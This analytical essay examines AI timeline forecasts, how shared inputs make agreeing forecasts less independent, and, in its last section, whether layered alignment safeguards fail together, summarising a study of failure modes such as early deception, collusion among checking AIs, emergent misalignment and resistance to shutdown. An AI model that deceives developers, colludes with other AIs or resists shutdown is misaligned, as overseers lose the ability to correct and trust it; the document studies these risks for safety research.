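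More recent figures don't fit the model easily. According to 80,000 Hours, time horizons sped up in 2024, after developers began applying reinforcement learning, and have since doubled every four months. Compute growth shows no matching acceleration. The compute used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era, while 80,000 Hours estimates that all the compute available for training and running AI is now growing threefold a year. If research compute now grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, the model would predict that horizons double about every nine months.

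However, total compute includes the chips that serve customers, and a company can move some of those to research. It can also move compute between kinds of research, as companies did when they expanded reinforcement learning. So the figures are still consistent with horizons following research compute.

The constant in the model has probably changed. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year before 2024, it would have had to grow elevenfold a year afterwards to explain the faster doubling by itself, and total compute is growing far more slowly than that. More likely, a new training method got more out of each unit of compute. A forecaster can't assume that another such method will arrive on schedule, but a model fitted to the years before this one will underestimate the starting point.

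By September 2026 the leading models could complete tasks of more than 16 hours with a 50% success rate, and tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate. The table projects these figures forward at three speeds, counting a month as 167 working hours.

| Doubling time from September 2026 | Month-long tasks, 50% success | Month-long tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (recent pace) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
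| 7 months (older pace) | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 14 months (half the older pace) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

Even if progress immediately slowed to half its older pace, AI would complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate about three years before the 2033 date that Whitfill and colleagues projected, because rapid growth since 2024 has already brought AI much of the way there. A slowdown would still matter, especially for reliable work. The slowest row reaches month-long tasks almost three years later than the fastest at a 50% success rate, and almost five years later at 80%.

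### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Forecasters often list more compute and better algorithms as separate sources of progress. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that reduction came from.

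They first trained small models with and without particular innovations. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that all the changes together would cut compute 21.7-fold, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold because the innovations' effects partly overlapped. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested still gave a total saving below 100-fold.

They then found that the savings grew with scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older type of network, the LSTM. In their experiments, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimate that the saving was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute used in 2017, and that at 2023 amounts, switching from an LSTM to even an early transformer reduced the compute needed by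 a factor of 352. The other large gain, a further factor of 3.7, came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and it also grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total saving of 3,360-fold. Those two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into sums. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore be the result of growth in compute, which makes an existing idea more valuable each year. Someone who treats compute and algorithms as independent routes would count that part twice.

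How fast algorithms seem to improve also depends on which model they are compared with. As developers train larger versions of one type of modern transformer, its efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over a plain transformer stays at twofold.

The 88% figure is an extrapolation from scaling experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The results could change with better settings for large LSTMs. The 3,360-fold saving is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain, perhaps because better training data contributed. The study ends in 2023, so it does not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning.

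Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar division from published results and their own small experiments. They class the transformer as an advance whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute. Other improvements help at any scale, including FlashAttention (a faster way of doing the same calculations) and layer normalisation (which keeps training stable). In their experiments, these together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold. They disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about the mixture of experts, a major design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Sanderson and colleagues think it helps mostly in very large models and put its gain at about sevenfold, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a twofold gain at every scale.

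Barnett (2025) concludes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of calculations, although some of those needed many chips for a short time.

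The results are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations and Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute each one saves. The transformer's inventors, for example, ran their experiments on one machine with eight older chips, about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s, so they could have invented it under Barnett's cap on hardware. But most of its value came later, when companies trained transformers with far more compute, so it would have been worth much less under a permanent cap.

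They might also have overlooked it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that depends on scale can look ordinary in small experiments, so researchers who lack compute may discard the ideas that would help most. Sanderson and colleagues saw something like this when they tested scale-dependent changes, which made their smaller models worse and matched the standard design only in the larger ones.

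Barnett's figures also leave out a lot of compute. They cover the experiments in the published papers, but not earlier failed attempts or later tests at full scale. They also omit work at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all training after pretraining. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute used to develop them grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. However, researchers who were short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner, so the amounts they used overstate what they needed.

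### When one driver slows, does another take over?

People who expect AGI soon have a good answer to the worry about shared causes. Researchers notice when a method's gains are shrinking and shift their effort to another. 80,000 Hours observes that each time one driver seemed to be running out, as pretraining did in 2024, another appeared and kept progress steady or sped it up. In recent years this has happened every year or two.

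Alexander extends the argument to the whole approach in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). While language models keep improving with scale, the leading companies have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it left off. A completely new method might also come sooner than sceptics assume. The transformer is nine years old, and a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law puts the chance of waiting more than t years for another advance of the same size at 9 ÷ (9 + t). That gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of an advance within three. This is a guess based on a single interval, but it does show that AGI could arrive in the early 2030s even if it needs a new method.

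If money and talent move this way, the routes are negatively dependent. Suppose current methods have a 50% chance of producing AGI by some date and a replacement has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If companies pursue the replacement seriously only after current methods fail, its chance might be 50% in that case and 10% otherwise, which raises the total to 75%. If a shared chip shortage reverses those two figures, the total falls to 55%.

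Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why current methods fail. When a particular technique runs out of text or stops improving, its chips, money and staff are available for the next one. The history that 80,000 Hours describes consists of failures like that. But a slowdown in compute would also hold back the replacement, which would need the same chips. Alexander expects a new method to catch up quickly because companies have already built the data centres to scale it up, so its success depends on the same investment that language models need.

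80,000 Hours forecasts that new drivers will emerge if compute and research talent keep growing. Both grew rapidly throughout the period when one driver kept replacing another, so we can't infer from that period how often replacements would appear if growth slowed.

US export controls deny the Chinese company DeepSeek the most advanced chips. This scarcity did not stop DeepSeek from keeping up with the usual trend in efficiency, but there is little sign that it pushed the company ahead. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better. But the two companies differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. 80,000 Hours calculates that DeepSeek-V3 was about ten times as efficient as GPT-4, released two years earlier,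 which is roughly the normal rate of improvement.

AI itself could make up for a shortage of human researchers. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep time horizons on their old path. This estimate is based on the values Whitfill and colleagues use when they add researchers to their model. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, so nearly all of the increase in labour would have to come from AI.

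That is a lot, but parts of research are already changing that fast. 80,000 Hours reports that, in surveys of Anthropic's employees, the boost AI gives to coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. If research were all coding, this would be more than enough, but the other work quickly becomes the limit. When coding is half of a job, making it ten times faster only about doubles the worker's total output.

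Experiments also still need chips, however quickly AI writes the code. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued that compute and data would soon limit a large increase in research effort if they didn't grow too. He added that most important software innovations seem to require compute to discover and to work only at large scale, much as Gundlach and colleagues later found for the transformer. He gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. Erdil wrote this in April 2025, before most of the recent gains in AI coding, and he called his own arguments "not very strong".

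Thomas Kwa is more optimistic about AI labour in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). Kwa assumes that growth in compute and human staff slows after 2029, but still gets a median date of late 2032 for AI to automate 99% of AI research and development. In this model, automation makes up for much of the slowdown by letting people concentrate on the remaining tasks.

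Kwa thinks progress would stall only under something like a combination of three conditions: growth in both compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody can find a better architecture, and companies can find nothing new worth spending resources on. Companies have already scaled up pretraining, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and longer thinking, and Kwa thinks one or two more such methods could keep progress going. Multiplying the individual probabilities of the three conditions would give a small probability of a stall. But slower growth in compute means fewer and smaller experiments, which makes it harder to find a better architecture or recognise a new use for compute. A stall is therefore more likely than that product, unless AI researchers can get much more out of each experiment.

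## Do several forecasts that agree count as several pieces of evidence?

Kwa's date of 2032 is close to several other recent forecasts, which put AGI or the automation of AI research within a few years of 2030. Together, these forecasts may provide little more evidence than one of them alone, because forecasters read one another's work, borrow one another's figures and often start from the same measurements. Their agreement would be a strong reason to believe them if each rested on separate evidence.

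### The effective number of sources

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as a given set of dependent ones. Suppose that n forecasters estimate the same date. They are equally accurate, so each one's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

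σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If m forecasters had independent errors, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide tend to be "remarkably low". For ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent forecasters is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8.

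| Forecasters | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Limit, 1 ÷ ρ | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many join, for much the same reason that the beta-factor model has a floor. Each forecaster's error has a shared part and an individual part. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part.

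Real forecasts are rarely equally accurate and equally correlated, as the formula assumes. Suppose one of three forecasts is a copy of another, and the third is independent of both. The average correlation is a third, so the formula gives 1.8 independent forecasts, which is correct for a simple average of all three. Someone who knew about the copy could discard it and have two independent forecasts. Knowing which forecast was copied can therefore be more useful than knowing the average correlation.

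The formula also requires the correlation between errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between forecasts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76–0.79 in medicine, 0.82–0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84–0.97 in sports forecasting. Those figures don't measure how often the experts were wrong together, because experts who are usually right will also agree.

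Broomell and Budescu also model why experts agree. Each expert's forecast is a weighted average of the available clues, plus some random error. Experts agree more when they give the clues similar weights, but agreement depends most on how strongly the clues correlate. Two people can therefore look at different indicators of AI progress and still reach similar forecasts, because the indicators tend to rise together.

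### Two models with the same error

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report was the best-known AI forecast of its time. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI with 2020 methods. Cotra based the estimates on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the total performed by animal brains over evolution. Cotra then projected when effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, would reach the required level.

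In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that built on this one. It added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research and so speeds up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. (Cotra's own overall median was 2050, which she brought forward to 2040 in 2022.)

In both models, algorithms improved by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, which means the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year. Over a decade, the lower rate makes compute go 14 times further and the higher rate 59,000 times further. With growth in compute included, effective compute rose 3.6-fold a year in the two models and 10.7-fold in the later estimate. The difference in algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and longer training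 runs, which neither model included, account for much of the rest.

Cotra's 30% came mainly from a single paper. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. Cotra then adjusted the rate downwards, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one but not yet at AGI. About a third of the error came from this adjustment and the rest from the original figure.

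Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easiest improvements. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Davidson's model calculated algorithmic progress from research spending instead of copying the 30%, but its starting rate came out about the same. Davidson also reused the method for estimating how much compute AGI needs, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out, and so did GATE, a later Epoch AI model.

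The second model included an estimate the first had left out, of how much sooner AGI would arrive if AI helped to build it. But it provided little additional evidence about the speed of algorithmic progress or the compute AGI requires. Anyone who treated 2043 and 2053 as separate measurements would have become more confident in a mid-century date because of an error that both models contained.

Two critics who examined the inputs did more to expose the problem. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than forecast. He also thought the model was overconfident because it gave some main inputs a single value instead of a range.

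In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030 for full automation of the economy. Epoch AI's growth rates accounted for only about half of the correction, though Astral Codex Ten credits the new date to them. Those rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the estimate of the compute required, reasoning that AI systems from 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together the changes gave late 2028, and the average across faster and slower scenarios was 2030. The second change is more debatable, since nobody had measured that 2.5% directly.

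A third forecast used the same image-recognition test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. They estimated how much less compute it would take to match AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the institute put these estimates and the superforecasters' forecasts of the cost of compute into Cotra's model, which gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Using Cotra's model thus made a ninefold difference even though the same people supplied the inputs, so a shared model can make forecasts agree when the forecasters do not.

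### What current forecasts share

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, maintains one of the most detailed current models. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take.

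Kwa derived the simpler model published by METR from this one, cutting the number of parameters from 33 to eight. Kwa dropped time horizons because the larger model was too sensitive to them. The parameter that determines whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could, by itself, move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model's date is for 99% automation of AI research, not the Automated Coder. Kwa gives that date as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

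Kwa describes the parameter values as "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". The model's near-term growth in compute agrees with Epoch AI's estimates, and its growth after 2030 approximates that in the AI Futures Model. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That is useful, but a simplified model with inputs taken from other sources cannot show that those inputs are right.

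| Forecast | Use of METR's time horizons | Other shared material |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Set the compute needed for an Automated Coder | Effective compute, as in Bio Anchors |
| AI Futures Model, mid-2026 | One of three ways to set it | Surveys of Anthropic's staff |
| METR's simpler model | None | Structure and later compute growth from the AI Futures Model |
| Crox's update | None | Davidson's model, growth rates from Epoch AI |
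| Whitfill and colleagues | The quantity they forecast | OpenAI's spending plans |
| 80,000 Hours | Evidence of the recent pace | Surveys of Anthropic's staff |

If METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to real work, several of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) provides a small example of this dependence. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Both changes were partly a response to the same new version of METR's time horizons.

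The next update, in mid-2026, moved the dates slightly earlier. AI Futures Project also said it was somewhat more confident because it had better models and more evidence. It had added two more ways of estimating the compute needed for an Automated Coder, both intended to make the forecast less dependent on time horizons.

The first method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and assumed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, the model extrapolates the uplift minus one, which has to rise from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, which would take about 21 months at Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling. The other method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters think would correspond to an Automated Coder.

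Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer. They use different measurements, and METR's tests, staff surveys and company revenue could each have given a different year. But all three methods feed their results into the same model, with the same projections of compute and research. Anthropic also supplies much of the evidence for both uplift and revenue, and its revenue has grown partly because of better coding tools. Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three methods. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing, but conceded that its existing views might have influenced the choices.

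To allow for mistakes that would not show up in the model, one of the forecasters lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

### When a model's inputs move together

A single model's forecast can also look more certain than it is if the model ignores dependence between its parameters. Kwa's model runs many simulations, and in each one it draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a range, independently of the others. The spread of the resulting dates represents the forecast's uncertainty.

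The two parameters that matter most are how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much AI has to improve to automate a given amount of additional research. A high value of either delays the date. Suppose each contributes an uncertainty of two years, measured as a standard deviation. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 years. A correlation of 0.5 would make it 3.5 years, and a correlation of 1 would make it four.

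The effect is stronger at the extremes. Kwa notes that both parameters would have to be high to push the date past 2036. If each had a 10% chance of being that high, both would be high in 1% of simulations with independent draws and in 10% if they always moved together. They might well move together to some degree. For example, if the research left for people were mostly slow to test, new ideas would be harder to find and the work would be harder to automate.

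Ignoring some dependence could instead make the forecast too wide. AI may already do a larger share of research than Kwa assumes, which would bring the date forward. But then today's rate of progress already includes a lot of help from AI, which suggests that ideas are harder to find than they look. This would push the date back. Independently drawing values for AI's share of research and the difficulty of finding ideas produces some simulations with extreme dates that the evidence doesn't support.

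A larger omission is that the model gives compute and human labour one fixed path each. A fall in investment would slow both, but no simulation includes such a fall, so the spread of dates doesn't reflect that risk. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

In other models, dependence changes the forecast date. Epoch AI, in a review of forecasts published up to 2022, describes a model of when people will be able to copy a human brain in software. This requires several components, including scanning technology and neuroscience, and can't happen until the last one arrives. The model treats their arrival dates as independent, but Epoch AI notes that they probably aren't, because better scanners would speed up neuroscience. This is a series system, so if the components tend to arrive early or late together, the last one will on average arrive sooner than the model predicts, provided the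 forecasts for the separate components are right.

### Errors that forecasters share by chance

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether AI forecasters make independent errors. Its author, Theodor Spiro, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He calculated each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The correlations changed little when he removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

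With an average correlation of 0.77, the formula gives an effective number of about 1.2, from 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77). Spiro gives roughly 1.3 and concludes that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

But a high correlation between errors measured like this doesn't show that the models reason alike. Suppose two people forecast the chance of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. Both should always say 50%, but each says 30% or 70% at random, independently of the other. When a coin lands heads, both forecasts are too low, and when it lands tails, both are too high. The shared outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each person's errors, while their own mistakes contribute only 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.86, even though they share no mistakes in reasoning.

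For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Those forecasters answered different questions, and the share of error that comes from chance depends on the questions. The correlation among human forecasters on the same 568 questions would be a better baseline.

Some of the AI models' errors look like a shared fault. All three gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7–14 percentage points on average. Correlation doesn't capture this bias, because the calculation first subtracts each model's average error. Averaging the three models wouldn't remove the bias either, so the effective number is too high in that respect. The models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community, which suggests that their errors weren't only due to chance, although the community could follow the news and the models saw only the question and its background.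 GPT-4o and the other two models are now old, and newer ones might share fewer or more errors.

AI forecasts may not be independent of human ones either. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the AI models and the human forecasters tended to be overconfident about the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. But that figure comes from only five categories of question, and the similarity disappeared on questions settled later.

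Forecasts of AGI have the same complication as the coin tosses, because everyone is forecasting a single event. If a war over Taiwan stopped the production of AI chips, nearly all the current forecasts would turn out too early, even if people had made them independently. This should count as shared error when estimating how far the average forecast might be from the real date, but not when judging whether a second forecaster has caught the first one's mistakes. In the coin example, the effective number of forecasters is 1.07 for the first purpose and 2 for the second.

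### When agreement is informative

Agreement between forecasting methods is strongest as evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of ten decades, and that two methods each have a 60% chance of giving the right decade and otherwise give one of the other nine at random. If the methods are independent and give the same decade, it has a 95% chance of being right, because two independent errors would seldom match. If the second method always copies the first method's result, the chance stays at 60%. If it copies half the time and is otherwise independent, agreement raises the chance to about 70%.

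Epoch AI's review shows that different methods can indeed give very different answers.

| Method | Median date |
|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2052 |
| Time needed to copy a human brain in software | 2064 |
| Decades of AI research without success so far | After 2100 |
| Gaps between past transformations of the economy | After 2100 |
| Rate of major discoveries in AI | After 3000 |

Davidson wrote the forecast that is based on the record of AI research so far two years before he extended Bio Anchors. Its median is at least half a century later than his other model's, so forecasts by the same author don't necessarily agree. The methods in the lower half of the table use long-run historical patterns and ignore most of the detail about compute and algorithms. If they had also pointed to the 2050s, that would have been far stronger evidence than agreement from a second model built on Bio Anchors.

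The review also lists five forecasts that rest on personal or group judgement, with medians between 2039 and 2060. They overlap with Bio Anchors, so their agreement with it is not fully independent. One is Cotra's revised forecast, which used the same model, and another is by Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the table. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, had moved its dates earlier partly because it was giving less weight to historical patterns and more to models like Cotra's.

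By this standard, the agreement among Kokotajlo's three methods is moderately good evidence. Staff surveys and revenue don't share the quirks of METR's tests, so the forecast is less likely to depend on them. Kwa's model helps in a similar way, because it doesn't use time horizons and still predicts largely automated AI research in the early 2030s. Neither helps much if compute grows more slowly than expected or if algorithms improve more slowly (which could itself result from slower compute growth), because all these forecasts rest on similar projections of both.

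## Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

AI developers increasingly rely on several imperfect protections at once, so the safety of their systems depends partly on how often those protections fail together. A second protection adds little if it fails whenever the first one does, much like a second forecast that repeats the first one's errors.

### Why developers combine safeguards

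No single safeguard for AI works reliably. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output from models trained to refuse it. Input and output filters are vulnerable to some attacks, and people who review an AI's decisions tend to trust it too much. Preventing some harms may therefore take several layers of safeguards, known as defence in depth, such as a safety-trained model with filters and a separate monitor. Bengio and colleagues compare this to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection substantially although none fully prevents it.

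The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. OpenAI's core principles, set out in *How we think about safety and alignment*, include the line "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the layers by stage. Models under research stay in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors it closely. Public release calls for protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

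Bengio and colleagues define the layers as independent, but real layers may not be. Even the medical example has a common cause of failure, since people who distrust health advice may refuse both the vaccine and the mask. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI that predicts how its surroundings will change, sets a more modest standard, in which layers should use partially independent observations, models and authority so that one corrupted sensor or learned component doesn't defeat them all.

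### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine whether alignment techniques meet that kind of standard. They posted the paper in October 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026.

They compare the ten techniques from the earlier example, each of which fails 10% of the time, with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The ten together are far safer if they fail independently, but ten times as likely to fail as the single technique if they always fail together. With a beta factor of 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, so they are no safer than the single technique.

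Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose a technique already in use fails 10% of the time. If a second technique fails 5% of the time, and every one of those failures coincides with a failure of the first, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the second technique instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, that chance is 2%.

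The paper covers seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards the kind they rate highly.
- **Feedback from AI:** another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
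- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

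A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai consider seven of these too:

- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers are unwilling or unable to use it.
- **Capability leaps:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** from early in its training, a model pretends to share its developers' goals.
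- **Collusion:** AIs that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas, as researchers found after training models to write insecure code.
- **Hard-to-check work:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Dangerous generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in harmful ways elsewhere.

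The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means that the technique is prone to that failure mode, and an asterisk means that their written analysis gives "yes" instead.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability leaps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-check work | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
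| Feedback from AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear* | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No* | No* | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques have similar entries because they all adjust a pretrained model using judgements of its work. People cannot rate a statement accurately if they cannot tell whether it is true. An AI rater may be able to judge harder work, but nobody has shown that AI feedback works when the rater is much weaker than the model being trained, so a sudden jump in capability between generations could make it fail.

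Debate should make deception easier to catch, because each side has a reason to expose the other. Mathematical results support this under idealised assumptions. But the two sides might collude, and a human judge might be unable to follow a debate between superintelligent AIs. Representation engineering works on the model's internals, so it doesn't need anyone to judge the output. Its main weakness is that a model deceptive from the start might evade it, or that training with it might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

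Scientist AI is meant to remove the motive for deception by removing goals. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and it might develop goals anyway as it improved. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, which is expensive.

Experiments have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with human feedback. The entry for feedback from AI is instead based on that method's similarity to training with human feedback, because the original experiment mainly used OpenAI models and OpenAI has not said publicly whether it trained them with feedback from AI.

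### Counting the overlaps

The published version still contains the preprint's inconsistencies between text and table. In the text, Dung and Mai say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. Counting both raises its total from two failure modes to four. Their discussion supports counting deception, because it exempts only debate and Scientist AI from that failure mode. They also conclude that capability leaps are a failure mode for Scientist AI, though the table lists this as unclear. Counting it raises Scientist AI's total from one to two, with collusion still uncertain.

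For representation engineering, the discussion leaves out dangerous generalisation and describes the cost as moderate, whereas the table and the detailed analysis both include dangerous generalisation and treat the cost as low. The table is probably right about generalisation, since the discussion also says that all but one of the techniques are prone to it.

None of this affects the largest overlaps. Feedback from AI and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes. Human feedback and debate each have five of those six. Dangerous generalisation affects six of the seven techniques. If the written analysis is right where it conflicts with the table, 20 of the 21 possible pairs of techniques share at least one failure mode. The exception is the pair of representation engineering and Scientist AI.

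These overlaps limit what a developer gains by combining techniques. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes, any of which may defeat all three at once. Adding representation engineering reduces these to two, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Adding debate as well leaves only dangerous generalisation, which Scientist AI could in principle remove.

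In practice the last two steps may not be possible. The first four techniques fit today's training methods and combine easily. The original version of debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but today's models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. Scientist AI needs a new design and new training methods. Dung and Mai suggest that developers could keep some techniques in reserve and switch to them if a problem such as resistance to shutdown becomes serious.

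They also leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which make up much of the protection that developers describe. These work differently from training, so they may fail under different conditions. A sandbox, for instance, doesn't depend on anyone being able to judge the model's answers. But a monitor built from a similar AI model may well share the errors of the model it monitors, as the experiments on AI judges suggest.

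### Why the table gives no correlation

A "yes" in the table means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. It doesn't show how likely the condition is, or how often the technique fails when the condition holds. Calculating a correlation would require both of these probabilities, as well as the chance that two techniques fail together under the same condition.

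Suppose two techniques are both more likely to fail under a condition that holds 20% of the time. When it doesn't hold, each fails 1% of the time, and their failures are independent once we know whether it holds. If each technique fails 90% of the time under the condition, both fail about 16% of the time overall, and the correlation between their failures is 0.83. If that rate is only 10%, both fail about 0.2% of the time overall, and the correlation is 0.05. The table would show the same two entries in both cases.

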